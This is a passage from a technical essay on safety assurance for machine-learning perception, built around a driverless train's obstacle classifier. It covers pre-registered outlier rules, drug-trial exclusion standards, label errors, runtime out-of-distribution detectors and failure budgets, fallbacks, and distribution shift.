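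Robust methods discount large errors whatever their cause, so they also discount rare valid cases. Suppose one right object in ten belongs to a genuine but unusual kind with a value of 0.5, which replaces 2.6 in the sample. The median stays at 4.0, and the system will misplace every object of this kind. A camera classifier trained with a truncated loss can fail in the same way on people lying on the rails. Pictures of them are rare, so the errors on them are large early in training. The truncated loss then keeps these pictures from influencing training, and the errors stay large.

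Recent work on data cleaning supports this worry. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that the usual methods for correcting labels do worse on rare classes and can add errors there. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that when few of the data are faulty, the cases an automatic cleaner removes by mistake are mainly correct but difficult ones. It also warns that a cleaner can appear more accurate simply because it removes less, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of removals. In a study of crop maps, *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026), deleting every flagged training point was the worst policy on average, lowering the score by 1.1 points, while a more cautious filter raised it by 0.7.

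*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found no benefit from removing suspects either, and explains that a model needs difficult cases to define its boundary. This is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The suspects flagged by all three detectors made up less than 1% of the 870,514 apps, too few to change the score much, and the test data contained the same kind of label errors as the training data.

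*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists two alternatives to deleting an example with a suspect label: correcting the label, or keeping the image and ignoring its label. For rare hazards, correction is usually best because it keeps the labeled example.

### Why the rules must come before the results

Suppose the makers test the classifier on 10,000 independent pictures and find three dangerous errors. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is then about 7.8 in 10,000. An engineer looks at the three pictures, sees a raindrop on the lens in each, and removes them as outliers. The classifier made no dangerous errors on the remaining 9,997 pictures, so the limit falls to about 3 in 10,000, although neither the classifier nor the weather has changed.

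The 95% confidence then means little. Suppose a classifier's true failure probability is 6 in 10,000, twice the limit now claimed. The chance that it classifies 10,000 pictures without an error is only 0.25%. But if the engineers can find an excuse for nine errors in ten, the chance that no error is counted rises to 55%. The makers may still write "95% confidence" next to the limit, but they would approve this classifier more often than not.

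Even honest engineers can find reasons to remove many of the pictures that a classifier got wrong, because classifiers fail mostly on unusual pictures. The engineers do not look for the same flaws, such as raindrops, in the thousands of pictures that the classifier got right. The removals therefore depend on the classifier's answers, and the remaining pictures are not a fair sample of all pictures or even of pictures without raindrops.

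To avoid this, the engineers must choose the criterion without knowing the results and apply it to every picture. They could choose it after the test if they still didn't know the results, but they can be certain that nobody knows them only before the test.

Suppose the makers did this and their rule removed all 200 pictures with drops on the lens, including 197 that the classifier got right. The classifier made no errors on the other 9,800, which supports an upper limit of 3.1 in 10,000 on its failure probability. That limit is valid for a clean lens, but the train will also run in rain. If drops affect 2% of the classifier's decisions and it gets 1.5% of those wrong, as it did in the test, these failures, which the reported limit excludes, add 3 in 10,000 to the failure probability.

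Removing such pictures is legitimate only if the train recognises the same kind of input in service and responds safely, for example by braking. Otherwise the claim covers a narrower domain than the one the system operates in. If software on the train detects 95% of the affected pictures, the rest add only 0.15 in 10,000. The test must then use the same software with the same threshold, because automatic detectors also make errors. If people sort the test pictures by eye instead, they will remove some that the software would have passed to the classifier.

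As an exception, the train does not need a detector for faults that only the test equipment can produce, such as a recorder damaging a file after the camera has delivered a good picture. The makers still have to show that the losses are unrelated to how difficult the pictures are, because a recorder that fails in hard frost removes winter pictures from the test.

Even a rule set in advance can make the result worthless, as "remove every picture that an inspector finds difficult" would.

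### How drug trials handle the same temptation

Drug companies also have a strong interest in which data count, and regulators have long set rules for excluding data. In 1998 guidance on trial statistics, the US medicines regulator, the FDA, concedes that the statistical definition of an outlier is partly arbitrary. It finds an exclusion most convincing when it has a medical reason as well as a statistical one. The company should describe its procedure for handling outliers in the trial plan, and may refine the plan in a "blind review" before anyone learns which patients received which treatment.

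The guidance also states when a company may exclude patients who fail an entry criterion without risking bias. Staff must have measured the criterion before patients were randomly assigned to treatments, they must detect violations completely objectively, they must scrutinize all patients equally, and they must exclude every patient found to violate the criterion. For the train, this would mean measuring raindrops from the picture alone, running a program to compute that measure for all 10,000 pictures, and removing every picture over the threshold. The engineer who deleted three errors failed the equal-scrutiny condition by not checking the other 9,997 pictures.

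The rules are even stricter for studies that compare how two versions of a drug reach the blood. These studies are small, so one extreme value can determine the result. A 2024 guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises drug rules, forbids companies from removing a value solely because a statistical test flags it. They may remove it only if staff recorded a violation of the study plan when it happened. The guideline makes an exception for a person with almost no drug in the blood, who probably did not swallow it, but this generally may cover only one person per study. Companies must still submit all the data, with the extreme values marked.

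The questions and answers in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024) list acceptable reasons for excluding data, such as vomiting soon after taking the drug. Staff must document most exclusions before the laboratory analyses the blood samples. Test engineers could likewise finalise their list of exclusions before they run the classifier.

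These drug-trial rules are necessary for the train but not sufficient. A trial compares two groups, and a neutral exclusion rule affects both alike, so the comparison can stay fair. The train's test estimates how often a single classifier fails, and even a neutral rule changes that estimate if it removes conditions the train will meet. The train must also handle the removed cases in service, a requirement with no equivalent in the drug-trial rules.

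### Wrong labels and one-sided corrections

Engineers who suspect that a wrong label caused an error are often right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection that people had relabelled since its release. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Under a ban on correcting labels after a test, many correct answers would therefore count as errors.

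Engineers can overestimate a model's accuracy if they recheck only its errors. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on part of a benchmark of difficult images. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised its accuracy by 8 points. Counting only objects that were really in the picture raised it by 1 point, because the model also lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels.

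Medical regulators call this practice discrepant resolution. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA says that rechecking only the cases in which the new test and the comparison method disagree cannot produce valid accuracy figures. At least some of the cases in which they agree also need rechecking against a reliable reference.

Checking the labels takes a lot of work when the failure probability is low. If the makers recheck a random 300 of the 9,997 pictures on which the label and the classifier agree, and find no wrong label, up to 1% of the 9,997 could still be wrong. The labellers and the classifier could then both have missed about 100 people. To support a claim of a few failures in 10,000, the makers need a second, independent label for practically every picture, or staged scenes in which the engineers know where the dummy was.

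Auditors can save effort by concentrating on the most doubtful labels, and their estimate stays unbiased if they correct for the selection. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) gives every unchecked record a known chance of selection and weights each finding by the inverse of that chance. The limits on the estimate remain valid no matter when the auditor stops. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, against 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. A margin of 2 percentage points is still far too wide for the train.

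Lin and colleagues also stress that the direction of an error matters. The submitted labels in Kenya overstated a measure of biodiversity by 65%, partly because labelling a single common animal as a rare one can change the measure a lot. On the railway, if a picture with a person in it is labelled "track clear", a system that misses the person is counted as correct. With the opposite mistake, a correct "track clear" result is counted as a missed hazard.

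Label errors can distort a test more than they harm training. In the benchmark of *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, a model trained on cleaned data had a true average error of 0.136, but its measured error on uncleaned test data was 0.269. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) reports that excluding faulty samples from the test data noticeably lowered the measured error in reading handwriting, while retraining on cleaned data brought almost no further improvement. Removing difficult but correct samples would also lower the measured error, so a lower error does not show that the cleaning was right.

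### What an outlier rule contains

A usable rule has to settle what happens to a case from its discovery to the next revision of the rule. For raindrops on the lens, it might look like this:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which cases it covers, without reference to the classifier's answer | Drops hide more than 5% of the track area |
| Detection | The method and its threshold | The program that also runs on the train |
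| Decision | Who settles doubtful cases, and what they may know | Two inspectors who cannot see the classifier's output |
| Training | Whether to keep, correct or remove the case | Keep it, with a checked label |
| Testing | How the case counts | Separate count if the program flags it; main count if not |
| Operation | What the system does with such an input | The train brakes |
| Record | What an assessor can inspect later | Every flagged picture, the reason, and the result with and without it |
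| Review | When the rule may change | After each test, with effect only for the next one |

The rule treats training and testing differently because the classifier may still have to handle drops that the program misses. Reviewers also decide whether an anomaly has revealed a gap in the ODD. If so, the makers must extend it and collect test pictures for the new condition.

A default rule can cover anomalies that nobody foresees, such as a plastic bag wrapping itself around the camera during the test. Under this rule, any case without a rule of its own stays in the test and counts as it stands. If nobody can establish the correct answer, an output of "track clear" counts as a dangerous error.

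If a trial plan contains no procedure for outliers, the FDA asks for one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outliers' effect. It also asks for a discussion of the difference. For diagnostic tests, it suggests calculating the figures twice, counting unclear results once as positive and once as negative. A safety claim should rest on the less favourable figure.

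The default is strict enough that a good classifier can fail its test because of a freak event. If a bag caused the failure, for example, the makers can write an outlier rule for bags and repeat the test with new pictures. Repeating the test is expensive and gives a bad classifier another chance to pass by luck, so the makers should also report the failed rounds.

A default rule helps only with anomalies that somebody notices. The old picture of an empty track counts as another success, because it looks normal and the classifier's answer matches the label. Kaakai and colleagues recommend comparing independent inputs of different kinds to guard against such inliers. On the train, the wheel sensor could provide a check on the camera. If the wheels turned between two time stamps but the picture did not change at all, the recorder has probably stored the same picture twice.

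## Recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation

The rule for raindrops works because the makers know what to look for and can put a program on the train to detect it. But they will not anticipate every input. Qiushi Guo (2024) points out in *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System* that no training set can contain every kind of obstacle. A runtime detector is meant to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training and test data did not contain, so that the train does not act on the classifier's output for them.

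### A score, a threshold and a choice

The detector gives every picture a score, which should be higher the less the picture resembles the training data. If the score is below a threshold the makers set beforehand, the train uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and uses the fallback, such as braking. Statisticians call this a reject option.

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms by rejecting familiar ones. Researchers usually compare detectors by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but the train uses only one, so an assessor needs to know how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses at that threshold.

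Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* how a car's sign detector can go wrong on different kinds of input. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may hardly occur in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how developers trained it. A score that only compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to flag that last sign.

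### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

The cheapest score uses the classifier's own confidence. Its last layer computes a number *z* for each class and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*ₘ)).

The largest share is the confidence, and the detector rejects the picture if this confidence is low. With *z* = 4 for "track clear" and *z* = 1 for "obstacle", the confidence is 95%. Because only the difference between the *z* values matters and the shares always add up to 1, even a very strange picture that fits neither class can get a high confidence.

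Other detectors look at the layer before the last, where the network has reduced the picture to a list of features *f*, often several hundred numbers. From the training data, the engineers calculate the average features *μ*ₖ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class,

*d*² = min over *k* of (*f* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*ₖ).

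The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 4. A simpler variant measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

Engineers can detect unfamiliar inputs without using the classifier by training a separate density model. This model estimates how probable each picture is under the training data distribution, and the detector rejects improbable pictures.

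Finally, separate sensors can check the conditions of the ODD. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) divide such conditions into measurable bands for automated parking. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the densest fog band covers visibility below 60 metres. A statistical model then combines the measurements with other evidence to estimate how far the object detection can be trusted. The researchers also refine the limits automatically from simulation runs. Somebody should check such limits, because the published rules contradict each other. One rule puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same light, fog and sun if there is little rain.

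Sensor checks are also useful when a component must operate in conditions its model does not cover. In the aviation example of Kaakai and colleagues, the take-off function also has to work at airports below sea level, but there are too few data from them to train the model. The component must therefore use the altitude to keep those inputs from reaching the model and handle them in another way. An altimeter or a rain gauge can reliably identify inputs outside the model's range of altitude or rainfall, but neither would detect an unexpected object such as a sofa on the track.

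### What a detector does to the failure budget

A system with a detector can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting an answer and then failing in the fallback. If "wrong" means wrong in the dangerous way, then

P(danger) = P(accepted and wrong) + P(rejected) × P(fallback fails, given a rejection).

In the earlier example, 1% of the train's inputs were unfamiliar and the classifier failed on 20% of them, which brought the failure probability to about 21 in 10,000. Suppose the makers add a detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and rejects 5% of the familiar ones by mistake, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 rejections. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the new failure probability is:

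| Source of danger | Calculation | Per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input missed by the detector | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Familiar input accepted, answer wrong | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.0001 | 0.94 |
| Input rejected, fallback fails | 0.059 × 0.001 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 2.53 |

The detector has made the train about eight times safer, but the inputs it misses are enough on their own to use up the whole failure allowance of 1 in 10,000. To meet the claim, the makers could halve the classifier's failure probability on familiar inputs and raise the catch rate to 97.5%. Even then, the fallback would have to fail no more than once in about 20,000 rejections.

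If the camera takes ten pictures a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means a false rejection every two seconds on average, which is too often for the train to brake each time. The makers could have the train brake only after five rejections in a row. That would happen by mistake about once in 90 hours if false alarms were independent, but a single harmless shadow can easily cause all five. Waiting for five rejections also delays braking by half a second, in which a train at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

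Nobody can measure the 20% error rate on inputs that have not yet appeared. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) therefore count every input from outside the intended scope as a failure. Their example is a car intended for public streets in Germany that may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. To support this limit with 99.99% confidence, it must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 pictures of stop signs in a test. If 0.05% of its inputs come from outside the scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France, about 0.15% is left for the German streets. With the same assumption for the train, even a detector that caught 99% of the unfamiliar inputs would let through enough to use up the budget.

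The catch rate itself is just as hard to establish, because measuring it requires a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs that the train will encounter. If the makers had such a sample, they would put it into the test data, and the inputs would no longer be unfamiliar. Collecting enough inputs would be easier. By the rule of three, about 120 unfamiliar inputs without a miss would support a catch rate of 97.5% if the sample were random, and engineers could collect that many in a week.

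### Why errors and misses may coincide

The calculation in the table multiplies the 5% of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses by the 20% that the classifier gets wrong, which is correct only if the two kinds of error are independent. In the worst case, the classifier gets every missed input wrong, and the contribution is 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, which is five times the whole budget. In the best case, the classifier gets every missed input right, and the contribution is zero.

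The result is likely to be closer to the worst case if the detector uses the classifier's features, because the same features can then cause both a wrong answer and a missed alarm. Suppose somebody under a grey blanket lies between the rails, and the network's features for the picture are those of ballast. The classifier outputs "track clear" with high confidence, and the detector raises no alarm because the features are close to those of thousands of pictures of empty track.

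*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses this problem for aircraft. EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes monitoring the representation and discarding an answer if the internal features that the network normally relies on are absent. This could catch a confident but unfounded answer about a normal-looking picture. It would not help with the blanket if all the features of an empty track were present.

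### When detection can be learned

Developers normally have only familiar inputs for training a detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when that is enough. They consider many possible situations, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation.

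Recognising unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general if they can overlap with familiar ones. If the training data include low sun but no broken exposure control, the all-white picture mentioned earlier could be familiar or unfamiliar, depending on its cause. Whether it is better to accept or reject the picture depends on how often each cause occurs, and the training data show only how often low sun occurs, however many examples of it they include.

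Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs may lie. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, but a million pixels with 256 grey levels allow 256 to the power of a million, which is too many for this exception to help in practice. The prospects are better if unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC.

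Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allow the number of examples needed to depend on the distribution. Detection is still not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs merely don't overlap, but it is when they are always more than some known distance τ apart. The algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

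Even if railway scenes varied in only ten ways, with ten steps for each, filling the region would take ten billion examples. Measuring distance pixel by pixel is also a problem, because a person far down the line covers only a few pixels, so pictures with and without that person are almost identical.

These theorems concern algorithms that must cope with every unfamiliar distribution in a large set, so a particular detector may still work on a particular line. But the theorems mean that its makers cannot show this from familiar data unless they can justify an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

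### The dispute over what detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common scores do not measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that the classifier cannot decide between its known classes, and a large feature distance means that the features are unusual, but an unfamiliar input need not cause either. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then used the Mahalanobis score to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog.

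They also tested 14 networks on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The false alarm rate is 5%, the same as the train's, but the catch rate is below 40% instead of 95%. At that catch rate, missed inputs would contribute at least 12 in 10,000 to the train's failure probability.

The usual remedies did not solve the problem:

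- An additional class for "anything else" helped only with inputs like those used to train it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have handled.
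- Ensembles, which compare the answers of several networks, become less useful with more training data, because the networks come to agree.
- Larger networks helped slowly. Even with the largest, a linear classifier that had seen both kinds of images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues call this remainder irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have reduced it.

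They object to density models because an input with low density under the familiar distribution is not necessarily more likely to come from the unfamiliar one. If familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values one around 2, both with standard deviation 1, a perfect density model of the familiar values gives 2 and −2 the same score. But the unfamiliar density is about seven times the familiar density at 2 and about 1/400 of it at −2. The objection is correct if one knows where the unfamiliar values lie, but the train's makers do not, so it is reasonable for them to be suspicious of both values.

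Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised one AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, the paper found a gap between ordinary detectors and those that have seen unfamiliar data, and treated its results as support for Li and colleagues.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it discards rather than by the unfamiliar inputs it detects. Rejecting an unfamiliar picture doesn't help if the classifier would have labelled it correctly, and a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. The accounting formula supports their view because it counts accepted answers only when they are wrong.

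### Detectors on runways and people

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors in this way in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. A small neural network had to find the runway in 2,212 synthetic pictures of landings on 79 runways that it had not seen in training. They counted its answer as wrong if it missed the runway or placed it too inaccurately, which happened for 20.2% of the pictures. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. Another flagged pictures with extreme brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. A third rejected answers for which the network's internal values lay outside the range seen with correct answers. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

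| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other and together remove about half of the wrong answers, but the monitors do this by rejecting 41% of all pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of wrong answers, not much less than the monitors' 9.7. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than random rejection. More than one in six of the answers that pass all three monitors are still wrong.

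The results on artificially damaged pictures depended on the damage. The image property monitor rejected practically every picture with added noise, including the many that the network got right when the noise was slight. With medium "frosted" blur, which resembles ice on a lens, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures, and the monitor accepted most of these errors (32.7% of all the pictures). Dario and colleagues defend the combination of monitors as a framework, but concede that these monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

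A monitor can perform better if developers train it on the classifier's own failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for a program that detects people in photographs. They labelled each picture unsafe if the program had overlooked anyone in it. Their monitor compares the program's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and raises an alarm when the two do not match. It separated safe from unsafe pictures with an AUROC of 0.929 on 2,693 ordinary test pictures. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs reached only 0.525 to 0.543, so their scores were almost unrelated to whether the program had overlooked somebody.

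At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of people that the program found in accepted familiar pictures rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded pictures, in which the program is more likely to miss at least one person. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Over six kinds of unfamiliar pictures, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel pictures, but its results support that figure only for familiar ones. The monitor improves on older methods, but it helps least on unfamiliar inputs, which runtime detectors are meant to handle.

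Hodge and colleagues defend runtime detection as one part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. In their view, a monitor checks whether the design assumptions still hold. This is less demanding than guaranteeing that no wrong answer gets through, and imperfect detectors can contribute to it.

### Stopping, flying on and asking a doctor

A train has one of the best fallbacks, because it can usually stop and a stationary train is usually safe. But it has to start braking early. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that long braking distances require obstacle detection at much greater range than on roads. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 550 metres to stop. If the detector rejects the image only when the obstacle is 300 metres away, the train will still hit it at nearly 70 km/h. Stopping is also a poor choice in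 a burning tunnel. Slowing down is a milder response. At 20 km/h the same train can stop within about 22 metres, and a false alarm delays it by minutes instead of halting the line.

*RailVQA* (2026) describes a fallback to a second model. In its example, the ordinary detector reports no objects in twenty consecutive frames, although a bicycle is lying across the rails. The system then instructs a large vision-language model to ignore this report and examine the images itself, and the model finds the bicycle. This is a single staged case. On most lines nearly every sequence shows no objects, so this trigger would keep the second model in use most of the time, and safety would depend heavily on it.

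Because an aircraft cannot stop in the air, the crew or the autopilot must continue with other instruments or abort the landing and climb away if the landing system rejects a picture. Both take time, and a second attempt also takes fuel. A rejection at high altitude is therefore harmless, but one a few seconds before touchdown may leave no good option. Such rejections would be routine with the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested.

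In medicine, the usual fallback for an unfamiliar input is to refer the case to a doctor. If a program reads 1,000 scans a day, a false alarm rate of 5% adds about 50 referrals a day. The delay from a referral matters little in routine screening but a great deal for a suspected stroke. The doctor can also be wrong, and the referred scans are probably harder than average.

The accounting formula uses the fallback's failure probability *given a rejection* because the conditions that cause rejections often weaken the fallback too. Snow that covers the lens also makes the rails slippery, and a driver who takes over in fog may see no more than the camera did. A brake that works 9,999 times in 10,000 on dry rails may fail much more often on the days when the detector triggers it.

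Alerts still need follow-up after the train has stopped. Hodge and colleagues want makers to plan in advance how they will respond to each alert, assess its consequences and correct the cause. One rejected picture may only show a one-off object such as a sofa, but if rejections increase from month to month, the line itself may be changing.

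## What a stable operating environment is and how it changes

If a detector rejects more pictures each month, the railway line may have changed since testing. The engineers used pictures from the past to support a claim about the future. Statistics can justify generalizing from a sample to the population it came from, but test data cannot show whether next year's pictures will belong to the same population. The makers have to assume that they will, so Braband and Schäbe require an operating environment that does not change.

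### A constant joint distribution

Let *x* be a picture, *y* its correct answer, and *P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) the probability of encountering them together at time *t*. The environment is stable if *P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) stays the same from when the test data are collected until the end of the period the claim covers.

An operating environment is stable when the mix of pictures the classifier receives and their correct answers do not change over time. Freezing the classifier does not ensure this, because it only guarantees that the same picture always gets the same answer. A busy junction with frequent storms is stable as long as storms and traffic remain as frequent as before, whereas shrubs slowly growing towards the rails make even a quiet branch line unstable.

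Whether an environment with a regular cycle counts as stable depends on the period the claim covers. Suppose rainy nights make up 10% of decisions over the year but 20% in November. By the earlier calculation, the failure probability is 0.95 in 10,000 over the year and 1.4 in 10,000 in November. If every year repeats the pattern, the environment is stable from year to year but not from week to week. The makers can then claim 1 in 10,000 as a yearly average, but they should state that it is an average, because passengers face a higher risk in November.

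In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki listed drift away from the training data among the unsolved obstacles to applying the road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. In the same year, Kuwajima and colleagues warned that the gap between test data and operation widens over time after development.

### Three ways the distribution can change

The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

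*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*) *P*(*x*|*y*).

Here *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that each answer is correct for a given picture, and *P*(*x*|*y*) describes what the pictures with a given answer look like. Each kind of shift changes one factor but not the one it is multiplied by.

| Kind | Changes | Stays | On the railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y*\|*x*) | New rolling stock runs on the adjacent track |
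| Label shift | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x*\|*y*) | More people cross the line, but they look as they did before |
| Concept drift | *P*(*y*\|*x*) | *P*(*x*) | The operator declares fallen branches to be obstacles |

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes the same three kinds of change in medicine, where the causes include new equipment, different patients and revised clinical guidelines.

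Under covariate shift, the classifier's chance *e*(*x*) of a dangerous error on a given picture *x* stays the same, and only the weights *P*(*x*) in the sum *p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *e*(*x*) change. The makers can estimate the new *p* by reweighting their old test results, unless the new pictures are of a kind they never tested.

The share of pictures in which the classifier misses an obstacle is *p* = π*m*, where π is the share of pictures with an obstacle and *m* is the share of those that the classifier misses. Label shift changes π but not *m*, so if people appear in 1 picture in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, *p* doubles.

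Concept drift can suddenly raise the failure probability *p*. Suppose one picture in 5,000 shows a fallen branch, and the classifier correctly outputs "track clear" for each of these. When the operator's new rule takes effect, those answers become dangerous errors and add 2 in 10,000 to *p*, even though the pictures have not changed.

Real changes often combine covariate shift with a change in the correct answer for a given input. Replacing a lens alters the picture of every scene, which looks like covariate shift. If the new lens is blurrier, a distant person may also produce the same smudge that a signal post used to, so the correct answer for that smudge changes too.

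*Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* isolates the effect of the equipment. Researchers repeatedly scanned one phantom, a physical model of a patient with three aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), and varied only the radiation dose and the reconstruction method, which is how the scanner computes its images. A commercial detection program gave consistent results at medium doses and inconsistent ones at low doses. With one reconstruction method, it also became inconsistent at doses above 14 milligray. Neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms at every dose above 2 milligray.

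Such changes are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 X-ray systems, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found that settings differed between systems and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure how this affects AI software. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested the effect of an update in ultrasound, and found that some models still performed well afterwards while others generalised poorly.

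### Change that the system causes

Some changes happen because the system works. People keep off a railway partly because they cannot rely on trains to stop. Once local people learn that the driverless train brakes for anyone on the track, more of them may take the short cut across it. This would raise π, and with it the failure probability π*m*. No test before the start of service can contain this behaviour. Running the classifier in idle mode would not reveal it either, because a classifier that does not control the brakes gives people no reason to expect the train to stop.

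Staff also adapt to the system. *From model failure to system harm* reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that doctors respond less and less to a program's prompts over a series of colonoscopies. The classifier may remain just as accurate while the people who act on its output become less attentive. On the railway this would weaken the fallback, because a controller who has cleared two hundred false alarms is more likely to clear a real one.

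Kopanitsa (2026) points out in *Validation is not enough* that using a clinical system can also influence the outcomes that analysts later use as labels. If a correct sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the record may show a false alarm.

### Which changes show without labels

Labels are expensive, so operators would like to detect changes from the pictures alone. They can in principle detect covariate shift this way, because the pictures are different. They can use the comparisons described for test data, with last year's pictures in place of the target distribution.

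Label shift shows only indirectly. Let *s* be the share of obstacles that the classifier detects and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of "obstacle" outputs is then *q* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*, so the makers can solve for π:

π = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This requires *s* and *f* to stay constant, which is a demanding condition for rare hazards. With *s* at 99% and *f* at 1 in 1,000, *q* rises by less than 5% when the share of pictures showing people on the track doubles from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. An increase in false alarms from 1.00 to 1.05 in 1,000 would raise *q* by about as much.

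No monitor can detect pure concept drift without labels for the new cases. If *P*(*x*) stays the same, so does the distribution of everything that a program can compute from *x*, including the classifier's outputs, its confidence and the detector's scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise concludes that only labelled data can reveal such a change. The monitor that Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues propose in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses no labels for the new cases, so it cannot detect pure concept drift.

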